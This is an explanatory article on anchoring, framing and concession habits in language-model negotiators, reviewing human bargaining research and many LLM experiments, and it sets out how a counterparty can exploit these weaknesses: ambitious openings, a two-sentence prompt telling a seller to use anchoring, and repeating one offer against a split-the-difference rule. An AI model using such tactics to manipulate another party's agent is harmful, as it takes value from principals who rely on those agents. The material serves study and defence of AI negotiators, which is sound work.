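# Anchoring, framing and other cognitive biases in language-model negotiators, and how they are exploited

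## How language models bargain and what counts as a bias

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can negotiate when given suitable instructions. A person or firm (the principal) tells the model what to buy or sell and what terms it may accept. The model then exchanges messages and offers with a counterparty, which may be a person or another model. Researchers want to know whether such models share the systematic errors that psychologists have found in human negotiators. Two of the best known are anchoring, a pull towards a number seen early, and framing, a change of choice when the same outcome is presented as a loss instead of a gain. A counterparty who knows about these errors can try to profit from them.

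### One sale between two models

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, set up a sale between two language models in an invented currency, the ZUP. The seller has one object, which cost 40 ZUPs to make. The buyer has 100 ZUPs to spend and values the object at 60. Neither model is told the other's figure. The seller names a price first, and the two take turns until one accepts or ten rounds have passed.

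The seller's 40 and the buyer's 60 are their reservation values, or limits, which are the worst terms each side would accept. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, and economists call that range the zone of possible agreement. Its width, here 20 ZUPs, is the surplus that the two sides divide. At a price of 45 the seller gains 5 and the buyer 15, so their surplus shares are 25% and 75%. At 55 the shares are reversed. In general, with a price p, a seller's limit s and a buyer's limit b, the seller's share is (p − s)/(b − s) and the buyer's is (b − p)/(b − s). A price of 65 would be a loss-making deal for the buyer, meaning one that is worse than no deal.

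A negotiator's outside option is what it gets by walking away. In this game it is worth nothing, so both sides score zero if they don't reach a deal. In other negotiations, the outside option often sets the limit. If someone else has already offered the seller 46, the seller would do worse by selling at 45, so the seller's limit rises to 46 and the surplus shrinks from 20 to 14.

Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 games for each ordered pairing of four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, in their November 2023 versions, and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Most pairings settled below 50 on average. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying about 41 on average across sellers and so capturing 95% of the surplus. This is a little surprising because the seller always spoke first, and the human research described below suggests that speaking first is an advantage.

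### The standard experiment

Most later studies keep this design and enlarge it. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) drew 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings and gave each buyer and seller a private price limit. The limits overlapped in about 65% of the scenarios. In the rest, no price suited both sides and the right result was no deal, which tested whether a model could walk away. The seller posted a listing price, the buyer answered, and they alternated for up to ten rounds. Either could accept, reject or quit. Each model also wrote reasoning that the other could not see.

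The design separates binding offers from conversation by requiring a model to use one formal command to propose a price and another to send a message. In free-flowing text, "similar ones go for 50" could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Without knowing which, a researcher cannot compute either side's gain, measure how fast each side concedes, or establish that a deal took place. People or another model could label every transcript, but Bergemann and colleagues consider human labelling too slow at scale and model labelling unreliable. Models can still persuade and bluff in their messages. Bianchi and colleagues had used a lighter version of this design, with labelled fields for the offer, the message and the private reasoning.

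Prompts and misunderstood instructions can both produce behavior that looks like bias in these experiments. Bergemann and colleagues gave every model written advice on bargaining, including to open aggressively and to make smaller and smaller concessions, so an extreme opening offer in their data partly reflects the instructions. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 misread its goal in about 20% of its sales as selling for exactly 40 ZUPs, its own cost, instead of getting as much as possible. Low prices in those games reflect that mistake and are very weak evidence of anchoring. Stronger models presumably make this mistake less often, but it is a reason to look at transcripts as well as prices.

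### Departures from a benchmark

A bias here means a systematic departure from a stated benchmark, which specifies what an unbiased result would have been. Whether a result counts as biased therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked which division would satisfy a few reasonable conditions, among them that no available gain is wasted and that two sides in identical positions receive the same. He showed that it is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In the ZUP game, if each side values every extra ZUP equally, that product is (p − 40) × (60 − p). It equals 75 at a price of 45, 100 at 50 and 75 again at 55, so the solution is 50, the equal split. If the seller already has an outside offer of 46, the solution rises to 53.

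The equal split is useful for measuring how lopsided a deal is, but it doesn't reliably show whether anyone made a mistake. A buyer that pays 41 is far from the equal split but has served its principal very well. Nash's solution also assumes that both sides know both limits, which these experiments rule out. Other theories give different splits. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, for instance, the more patient side gets more.

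A better test of error is to change something that should not matter and see whether the outcome changes. Bianchi and colleagues did this with GPT-4 by multiplying every amount in the game by the same constant. The limits kept their proportions, so the price should have risen by the same factor. Instead, as the amounts rose, the object sold for a smaller fraction of the buyer's money. People may also have good reason to bargain differently over large sums, because the time spent haggling is worth more relative to a cheap item. That reason does little to justify the models' behaviour, since extra rounds carry no penalty in this game.

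It is hard to decide what information is irrelevant. An opening offer, unlike a random number, is relevant, because a seller who asks for a lot may really have a high minimum price. A buyer who knows nothing else should give the offer some weight. A buyer who raises its counteroffer after a high opening price may therefore be drawing a fair inference, and only the part of the increase beyond what that inference justifies counts as bias. Few experiments can measure that part directly.

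### What people do

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) introduced anchoring to psychology in *Judgment under Uncertainty* with an experiment using random numbers. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10, and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. They argued that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

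*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) tested anchoring in negotiations. In three experiments, whichever side made the first offer got the better result, and the size of that offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that contradicted the offer.

Many experiments followed, and their results do not all agree. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, a meta-analysis whose methods they registered in advance. Most of their results use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Positive values in the table favour the side making the offer. The last column gives the estimates from the statistical methods that corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to print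 striking results and leave out null ones.

| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gained by moving first instead of second | 80 | g = 0.42 | g from −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Correlation between first offer and final agreement | 53 | r = 0.62 | r of 0.37 or more |
| Value gained by an ambitious instead of a moderate first offer | 187 | g = 1.14 | g of 0.32 or more |
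| Effect of an ambitious first offer on reaching a deal | 13 | g = −0.42 | No bias found |
| Effect of an ambitious first offer on the other side's satisfaction | 41 | g = −0.40 | g = −0.34 |

The familiar advice to go first has the weakest support, since its benefit could be zero after correction. The evidence for opening with an ambitious number is stronger, and Petrowsky and colleagues added to it with two new preregistered experiments on 2,121 people. In one, buyers with a limit of $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant received opening prices of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but also made buyers think the negotiation was more likely to break down. The gains in the first three rows count only negotiations that ended in a deal (or, in some studies, only the counteroffer), so a seller who opens high may earn more per sale but make fewer sales.

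The effects also vary widely around these averages. For moving first, the researchers expect 80% of true effects to lie between −0.32 and 1.16. Effects on value were largest in negotiations over a single issue (g = 1.17), compared with 0.35 for two issues and 0.71 for three or more. Most model experiments have the models bargain over price alone, the setting where people are most susceptible. Effect sizes also grew with the gap between the experimenter's high and low offers, by about 0.045 in g for each extra percentage point. Comparing a model's g with a human g therefore means little unless the gaps are similar.

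Of the 374 effects, 366 come from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms. Seventy-seven of the 90 studies used Western samples, and only six were preregistered. Experienced negotiators with real money at stake may well behave differently.

The classic demonstration of framing uses a choice with no counterparty. Neale and Bazerman (1992), in *Negotiating Rationally*, describe a car company about to close three plants and cut 6,000 jobs. One plan saves one plant and 2,000 jobs for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everything and a two-thirds chance of saving nothing. About 76% of managers chose the certain plan when the outcomes were described as jobs saved, and about 22% chose it when the same outcomes were described as jobs lost. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when considering gains and accept it when considering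 losses.

Holding out in a negotiation is riskier than settling, so negotiators who think in terms of losses should be tougher. Neale and Bazerman found this in a simulated labour dispute over five issues. They told half the negotiators that any concession from their opening position was a loss to their side, and the other half that any improvement on the current contract was a gain. The loss group conceded less and reached fewer agreements.

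A market experiment repeated the test with two equivalent instructions, to maximise net profit or to minimise expenses. The profit group conceded more, closed more deals and earned more in total, while the expenses group earned more per deal. Which frame is worse for a principal therefore depends on whether missed deals or thin margins cost more. The article gives the direction of these bargaining results but not their size, so they are a weaker benchmark for models than the first-offer data.

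Neale and Bazerman's account may also help explain the low prices in the ZUP game. They note that human buyers tend to do better than sellers in laboratory markets even when neither side has more power, and suggest that sellers see the money they receive as a gain while buyers see the money they spend as a loss. Bianchi and colleagues guessed instead that the buyer's role leaves more room for tactics. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

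Negotiators also tend to settle late. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, found that agreements in laboratory negotiations bunched near the end of the allotted time. Changes in the bargaining conditions affected this pattern much less than they affected other features of the outcome. Similarly, in one sample of lawsuits, 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial. Late agreement is not necessarily an error. Whoever makes an offer at the last possible moment leaves the other side no time to make a counteroffer, so both sides have a reason to wait.

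A later experiment by Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, varied how much time people had to bargain. First proposals, concessions and settlements hardly changed. But under more time pressure, fewer pairs agreed on an equal split and more failed to agree, especially pairs whose first proposals were hardest to reconcile.

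## How far the first offer moves the final price

In human negotiations, the first offer and the final agreement have an average correlation of 0.62. Language models show at least as strong a link. Bianchi and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 play 100 more games of their ZUP sale, this time picking the seller's cost at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. The rank correlation between the opening price and the final price was 0.716. (A rank correlation compares two orderings. It equals 1 if the game with the highest opening also has the highest final price, the second highest has the second highest, and so on.)

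*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that better general reasoning had not weakened the link between the first offer and the final price. Over 100 games of self-play, in which copies of the same model negotiate with each other, the correlation was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. With each price expressed as a fraction of the surplus, where 0 is the seller's limit and 1 is the buyer's, most final prices lay close to the opening price.

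A buyer can settle close to the opening offer and still get a fair deal. If the seller's cost is 30 and the buyer's limit is 70, an opening offer of 50 splits the gain equally, so a buyer who settles near it gets about half. The correlation measures how well the first price predicts the last one, and it would be just as high if every seller opened too low.

### What else ties the two prices together

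The seller's cost affects both the opening price and the final price. A seller whose object cost 40 has to ask for more than one whose object cost 20 and refuse more low offers, so both prices would tend to be higher even if the buyer ignored the opening. The published coefficients pool games with different costs, so they mix this effect with any real anchoring.

Converting prices into fractions of the surplus was probably meant to deal with this, but it creates another problem. Each fraction is the seller's share of the surplus at that price, so the conversion subtracts the same cost from both prices and divides both by the same surplus.

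Suppose a seller opens at 50 in every game and the final price lands at random between 40 and 50. The opening never changes, so it cannot explain why some final prices are higher than others. But the correlation can still be high if each price is converted to a fraction of the distance from the lower limit to the upper one. When the limits are 20 and 60, an opening of 50 becomes 0.75 and a final price of 45 becomes 0.63. When the limits are 40 and 80, the same two prices become 0.25 and 0.13. The two fractions rise and fall together because the limits change. With limits spread as in this experiment, their correlation is nearly 0.8, about the same as the correlation found for Claude, and it would be higher if the final prices varied less.

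This case is plausible because both models' opening offers clustered at round numbers, especially 50. It shows that coefficients of this size can appear without any anchoring, but it doesn't prove that Claude and Gemini ignored the opening offer.

The same researchers also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Claude's correlation rose from 0.71 at a temperature of 0 to 0.90 at a temperature of 1, and Gemini's from 0.90 to 0.92. This is slightly better evidence of anchoring, because the added randomness presumably makes the opening price vary partly for reasons unrelated to cost, and the final price still follows it. But the evidence is still weak, because a higher temperature also randomises every later message.

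### Comparing buyers who know the same thing

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) shows how much private information can inflate these figures. Models bargained over a supply contract that set a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 and retailed for 60. The buyer knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, each negotiated against copies of itself for up to ten rounds. The buyer made the first offer in 1,080 negotiations and the seller in another 1,080.

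The table gives the correlation between the opening and final values of each term, first for all buyers and then separately for buyers with the same demand. The correlations use the values themselves, not just their order.

| Who opens | Buyers compared | Quantity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | All | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer | High demand only | 0.349 | 0.687 |
| Buyer | Low demand only | 0.310 | 0.628 |
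| Seller | All | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller | High demand only | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | Low demand only | 0.269 | 0.478 |

When buyers open, the overall correlation between opening and final quantities is as high as Gemini's in the ZUP game, but most of it disappears among buyers with the same demand. High-demand buyers opened by asking for 78 units on average and low-demand buyers for 42. Each group ended up with roughly the quantity it asked for because that was roughly what it needed.

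Pooling high-demand and low-demand buyers can also hide a link between the seller's opening offer and the final contract. Sellers, who do not know the demand, opened at about 60 units on average. Contracts then moved up for high-demand buyers and down for low-demand ones, so the seller's opening looks almost irrelevant (0.164) until the two groups are separated.

Within each group, the opening payment predicts the final payment much better than the opening quantity predicts the final quantity. A likely reason is that both sides had the profit formulas and could work out which quantity would maximize their joint profit. The payment only divides that profit, so calculating joint profit doesn't correct a poor opening figure. If so, a counterparty gains most by anchoring the terms that only divide the profit.

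The payment figures may still overstate the effect. They pool nine models and four settings for how impatient each side is, and an impatient buyer may both offer more at the start and pay more at the end. Larger orders also raise both the first offer and the final payment.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents running on the Qwen3-235B model negotiated the sale of a car, with the price and nine other terms open to discussion. In the 123 sedan sales examined, the first price named by either side strongly predicted the final price. The sales differed in how much each side cared about price compared with the other terms, but this had little to do with the final price. The permitted price ranges were the same every time (up to $45,000 for the buyer and from $25,000 for the seller), so differences in the seller's cost cannot explain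 the result.

The price barely changed with the other terms of the deal either. On average, it differed by no more than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave up its preferred model or interior and deals where the buyer did. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, and it is hard to see what else the agents based the price on. However, the agents chose their own opening offers, and whatever led a seller to open high could also have made it slow to concede.

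A cleaner test needs openings that vary for reasons unrelated to the limits. One way to get them is to have a program play the other side. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that picks its limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) at random, then bargains by fixed rules. Two simulated sellers with the same limit can therefore open at different prices. The benchmark has put 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each. It is designed to diagnose several bargaining skills, not to measure anchoring, but the same method would work well for studying anchoring.

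### Telling sellers to open high

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment to change the opening offer deliberately. Four models negotiated against copies of themselves over 161 products from Craigslist listings, with a target price for each side. They negotiated twice per product, which made 322 negotiations per condition. In the first condition, the seller had no special instructions. In the second, the prompt explained the anchoring effect and told the seller to use it by opening above its target. In the third, the researchers also warned the buyer, which lowered prices but did not remove the effect.

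To score the results, they needed a limit for each side as well as a target. They set these by formula, dividing the gap between the two targets in the proportions 3:4:3. The buyer's limit lies 30% of the way down from the seller's target, and the seller's limit lies 30% of the way up from the buyer's target. The buyer's utility at a given price is then

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − buyer's target)

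which is 1 at the buyer's target, 0 at its limit and negative beyond that. The seller's utility works the same way in reverse, and the two always add up to about 0.57.

One listing was a single-storey flat, with a target of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer. The targets are $1,020 apart, and the buyer's limit is 30% of that gap below the seller's target, or 2,550 − 306 = $2,244. Without the instruction, two copies of GPT-4o agreed on $2,150. This gives the buyer a utility of (2,244 − 2,150)/714 = 0.13, where 714 is the difference between the buyer's limit and target. With the instruction, they agreed on $2,450, which is above the buyer's limit and gives a utility of −0.29.

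A negative score here is not a loss-making deal in the usual sense. The agents never saw these limits, which exist only for scoring. Each buyer knew its target and that it could pay more "if the item is really good or there are other perks". A buyer that went $206 over its derived limit therefore broke no instruction. The scores do show how much prices moved, and they moved a lot for every model:

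| Model on both sides | Buyer's utility, no instruction | Buyer's utility, seller told to open high | Fall | Price rise as a share of the gap between targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | −0.04 | −0.41 | 0.37 | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.20 | −0.34 | 0.54 | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | 0.63 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | 0.41 | 29% |

All four falls are statistically significant. The last column is calculated from the formula, in which one unit of utility equals 70% of the gap between the targets. For the flat, a rise of 26% would be about $265 and a rise of 44% about $450.

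GPT-4o's smaller fall isn't strong evidence that it resists high openings better. Its buyers were already paying slightly more than the derived limit before anyone told the sellers to open high, so their results had less room to fall. After the instruction, GPT-4o sellers got almost exactly their target price on average.

Dividing each fall by the spread of the scores gives effects of roughly 0.9 to 1.7 standard deviations. The human average for an ambitious opening compared with a moderate one is 1.14 before correction for publication bias, so the models look about as susceptible as people. The comparison is loose because the human effect depends heavily on how far apart the two openings are, and here each seller chose its own opening. The spread also reflects the mix of products, which included a stool with targets of $13 and $15, where a single dollar changes the buyer's utility by 0.7.

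Every agent had a random personality, described with adjectives such as "very bold" or "a bit nervous". None of the five traits that varied predicted how far a buyer's utility fell.

### More than one number changes

The instruction did more than raise the first number. It told the seller to gain an advantage, and this may have changed how it bargained afterwards. The two negotiations over the flat suggest that it did:

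| Step | No instruction | Seller told to open high |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's opening | $2,550 | $2,750 |
| Buyer's first offer | $1,530 | $1,530 |
| Seller's second offer | $2,300 | $2,650 |
| Buyer's second offer | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Seller's third offer, accepted | $2,150 | $2,450 |

The opening rose by $200 and the final price by $300. The buyer made the same two offers in both negotiations, so the higher opening did not raise them. The seller made a smaller first concession ($100 instead of $250), and the buyer then accepted a price it might well have refused otherwise. In the second negotiation the seller also suggested it might include utilities and offer flexible lease terms, so the buyer may have got something for the extra $300. This is only one pair of dialogues, but it shows that the average effect can include tougher bargaining by the seller as well as anchoring of the buyer.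 The distinction hardly matters to a seller who wants to exploit the weakness, since a two-sentence instruction in the prompt produced the whole gain.

The sellers also ran less risk than they would in a real market, because the researchers let buyers go above their targets so that few negotiations would break down. Ambitious openings lead to fewer deals among people, but this experiment cannot show whether the same is true of models.

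Models and people seem to differ in how satisfied they report being with the result. People are usually less satisfied when the other side opens ambitiously. After each negotiation, both agents answered a questionnaire designed for human negotiators. On average, GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers were slightly more satisfied after paying more, and buyers using the other two models were only slightly less satisfied. For 32 of 50 sampled products, the GPT-4o buyer gave higher ratings in the condition where the price was higher. The buyer of the flat rated both the process and the relationship better at $2,450 than at $2,150.

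Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyer treats the seller's concession from a high opening as a success. The ratings are unstable. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the finished dialogues and asked for the ratings again, some averages moved by a whole point on the seven-point scale, far more than the differences between conditions. Even so, the ratings are a good reason for a principal to check the price instead of asking the agent how the negotiation went.

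### Changing only the asking price

A smaller experiment varies the first offer and keeps the instructions the same. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of simulated markets called AgoraBench. In the simplest one, a seller first offers a camera at either $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer names a price first. The table shows the average price that three of Google's older models paid.

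| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

For each extra dollar in the seller's opening price, 1.5 Pro paid about 42 cents more, 1.0 Pro about 49 cents more and 1.5 Flash about 18 cents more. In the example of the flat, by contrast, the final price rose by more than the opening price did. This difference fits the suspicion that the instruction to exploit anchoring also made sellers tougher later on.

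The averages have no margins of error, and a gap of $5 could easily be chance. In the benchmark's main tests in this market, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a deal only 72% of the time and 1.5 Flash 62%, so a different opening may also have changed which negotiations ended in a sale. Part of the increase may also reflect a reasonable inference about the seller's costs rather than bias.

Both experiments that varied the seller's opening offer used models that are now old. For newer models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, the evidence here is only correlational. It is quite possible that first offers move the strongest models of December 2026 less. The correlations give no sign that the effect declined between GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for the reasons above they are a poor way to detect a decline.

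### Whether it pays to open

In the camera experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.0 Pro both paid less when they opened than when the seller did. Compared with the version where the seller opened at the lower asking price, they paid $10 and $21 less, respectively. Oh and colleagues conclude that buyers may have a first-mover advantage, but their table shows that Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it opened than in either version where the seller did.

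The supply-contract study, which had far more negotiations, found almost no advantage to making the first offer. Buyers took 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, and who opened explained almost none of the variation in the split. This agrees with the human evidence, in which the benefit of moving first could be zero after correction for publication bias.

These results are compatible with the size of the opening offer having a strong effect on the final price. Moving first helps only if the offer is ambitious, and a model may by default open too mildly to gain anything. Moving first may also reveal information. Liang and Xu's buyers opened with the quantity they needed, which showed their demand to a seller who had been guessing. For a counterparty that does open, the better-supported tactic is to start with a demanding number.

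## Why the first offer moves the price

A demanding first offer could pull the final price towards it for several reasons. The recipient might follow a simple concession rule, such as always meeting halfway. It might reasonably infer that a seller who asks for a lot has a high limit. Or it might concede to an extreme demand even when it already knows the seller's limit. Not all of these are biases, and a counterparty would exploit each differently.

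### Splitting the difference

Bianchi and colleagues found that in games where GPT-4 bargained against itself, each new offer correlated strongly with the average of the previous two, one from each side. They call this splitting the difference and note that people often bargain the same way.

If both sides follow the rule exactly, the first two offers determine the final price. Call the seller's opening p₁ and the buyer's reply p₂, and let d = p₂ − p₁ be the step between them. The third offer lies halfway between the two, so the next step is −d/2. The step after that is d/4, then −d/8, and so on. These steps add up to d/(1 + ½), or two thirds of d, so the offers converge to

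p₁ + ⅔(p₂ − p₁) = (p₁ + 2p₂)/3

The table shows two negotiations that follow the rule. The buyer replies with 30 in both, and only the seller's opening differs.

| Offer | Seller opens at 60 | Seller opens at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's opening | 60 | 90 |
| Buyer's reply | 30 | 30 |
| Seller | 45 | 60 |
| Buyer | 37.5 | 45 |
| Seller | 41.3 | 52.5 |
| Buyer | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| Final price if they continue | 40 | 50 |

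Raising the opening offer by 30 adds 10 to the final price, so a seller can gain from a high opening even if the buyer learns nothing from it and has no tendency to anchor. But the reply counts for twice as much as the opening. A buyer who answers 90 with 15 instead of 30 brings the price back to 40, so under this rule it can be better to make the second offer. The formula doesn't include either side's limit, so a seller whose object cost 45 would move towards a loss-making deal at 40 unless it checked the price against its cost.

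A negotiator can exploit the rule more profitably by repeating the same offer than by opening high. If the seller opens at 60 and splits the difference every time while the buyer repeats 30, the seller's offers fall to 45, 37.5 and 33.8, and keep approaching 30. To test whether a model follows the rule, a program could play a buyer that never moves and check whether the model still closes half the gap each round.

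The existing evidence for the rule is weaker than what such a test would provide. Almost any gradual haggling produces offers that lie between the previous two, so a strong correlation with their average is not surprising. The rule also doesn't fit the two GPT-4o negotiations over a flat described earlier. Based on the first two offers in each, it predicts final prices of about $1,870 and $1,937, but the actual prices were $2,150 and $2,450 because the sellers conceded much less than half the gap.

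The camera experiment fits the rule a little better. Two of its three buyers paid 42 and 49 cents more for each extra dollar in the opening price, compared with 33 cents under the exact rule. It would explain the difference if those buyers also raised their first counteroffer slightly when the seller opened higher. The third buyer paid only 18 cents more, which is too little to fit the rule.

Bianchi and colleagues also changed the sale so that the buyer, played by GPT-4, valued the object at about ten times what it had cost the seller. Such a buyer should accept the seller's first price or ask for a lower one, but in 41% of games it made a counteroffer above the seller's price, compared with 11% for buyers with the usual valuation. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference.

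The researchers suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as a requirement for a successful negotiation. If so, it may have been moving from the seller's price towards its own valuation, since the buyer had not yet made an offer. The valuation would then have worked as an anchor too. If a seller asks for 60 and the buyer values the object at 400, even a small step towards 400 means offering more than the seller asked. The model is now three years old, and stronger models probably make this mistake less often.

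### What an opening offer reveals

A higher opening can reasonably raise a buyer's target price by half the increase. Suppose the buyer knows that sellers in some market ask for 30 more than their cost. An opening of 60 then implies a cost of 30, and an opening of 70 implies a cost of 40. If the buyer's own limit is 70 and it aims to split the difference between that limit and the seller's cost equally, its target price should rise from 50 to 55.

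This sensible buyer pays 50 cents more for each extra dollar in the opening price, about as much as the more susceptible buyers in the camera experiment, so the size of the effect cannot show whether a model is biased. A better test uses a number that carries no information.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes two main ways researchers test for anchoring outside negotiation. They either ask the model whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number before asking for an estimate, or show it a number unrelated to the question. Results from the first method are harder to interpret because the model may take the number as a hint.

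Some early work did not separate anchoring bias from reasonable use of evidence. In Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved their answers towards high and low hints, but most of the hints were relevant facts or predictions that a careful forecaster would also use. In August 2026, Borjigin and colleagues released AnchorBench, a benchmark that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

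*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) applied the same distinction to some of the newest models, using 50 questions with known numerical answers. Jhang multiplied and divided each true answer by 1.5 to get a high and a low anchor. The prompt presented these anchors either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. Since the numbers are the same in both versions, a model that separates information from noise should respond only to the anchors attributed to a reliable source.

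Jhang measured the response with an anchoring index:

ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

If the true answer is 120, the anchors are 180 and 80. A model scores 0 if it answers 120 both times and 1 if it repeats the anchors. With the random numbers, the average score was small for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.04 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and about 0.95 for Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B.

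In these results, the stronger models may have ignored the anchors only because they could answer the questions from memory. Jhang's preliminary screening found this problem with GPT-6.1 Sol. A buyer does not know the seller's limit, so a fair comparison with negotiation needs questions that the model cannot answer from memory.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, which no model could know, its median was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning it nearly repeated the anchor. The human figure is about 0.49. Naming the experiment in the prompt did not reduce the effect. The researchers first called this behaviour mechanical, but they now give equal weight to the possibility that using the anchor as the estimate is rational when no other information is available.

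The model's confidence also seems to matter. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied how irrelevant numbers shift the judgements of Llama and Qwen models. They found that less confident models shifted more, whether or not their original answers were accurate, and that high anchors had more effect than low ones. If the second finding carries over to bargaining, a seller would gain more from opening very high than a buyer would from opening very low.

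This suggests that anchors should be strongest when a model has little else to go on. The ZUP game is an extreme case because its object is unspecified and its currency is invented. A model may know the market price of a used phone or a bag of rice, and a confident estimate of that price should make a strange opening offer less influential. But knowing the market does not guarantee resistance. In a pricing task with an irrelevant number, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other models it tested gave the same price every time.

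None of these experiments involved a negotiation. The most direct test would be to tell a buyer that a random-number generator had chosen the seller's opening price. If the opening price still affected the final price, it could not be because the buyer had inferred the seller's limit from it, though the buyer could still be following a concession rule.

### When one side already knows the other's limit

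Another way to rule out such inferences is to tell the model the other side's limit before bargaining starts. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, did this with five models, each playing both sides of a sale. The buyer and seller each send a price and a message at the same time, for up to six rounds, instead of alternating offers as in most other experiments. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If they never reach a deal, both score zero.

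The goods were ten cheap groceries. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was drawn at random from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's from $2.10 to $3.00, so a deal was always possible. The researchers compared four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations per condition, and at least 97.5% ended in a deal.

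Knowing the other side's limit was a disadvantage for every model, although in theory it should be a large advantage. A seller who knows the buyer will pay up to $2.55 can hold out for a price just below that, since the buyer still does better by accepting than by walking away. The table shows the percentage of the surplus that each side captured, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share, both know | Buyer's share, only seller knows | Seller's share, only buyer knows | Buyer's share, neither knows |
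|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% | 40% |

The uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the surplus in all ten comparisons. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that this happens because the uninformed side makes an extreme demand and the informed side concedes towards it, though they did not test this separately. Elsewhere they attribute the uneven prices to deceptive informed agents and credulous uninformed ones, but if that were the reason, the uninformed side would lose.

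Information about limits cannot explain the result, because the informed side already knew them. A wish to be fair does not explain it either, because an informed seller could work out the equal split exactly and still accepted much less. A low bid might still suggest that the buyer will hold out, perhaps because the buyer wrongly believes the seller can go lower. With only six rounds, and nothing for either side without a deal, a cautious seller has some reason to give way.

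But a simpler explanation is that both sides open ambitiously and then meet halfway. Take a bag of rice with a seller's limit of $1.65 and a buyer's limit of $2.55, the averages of the two ranges. Suppose each side opens at the best price it thinks the other might accept. An informed seller, which knows the buyer's limit, asks for $2.55. An uninformed buyer bids $1.20, the lowest limit the seller could have. The midpoint is about $1.88, which gives the buyer 75% of the surplus.

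The same assumption predicts the results in the other conditions fairly well. The two sides open at $1.65 and $2.55 if both know the limits, and at $1.20 and $3.00 if neither does. The midpoint is $2.10 in both cases, which is an equal split. On this account, the informed side does worse because its knowledge leads it to open too modestly, and it could avoid this by opening as if it knew nothing.

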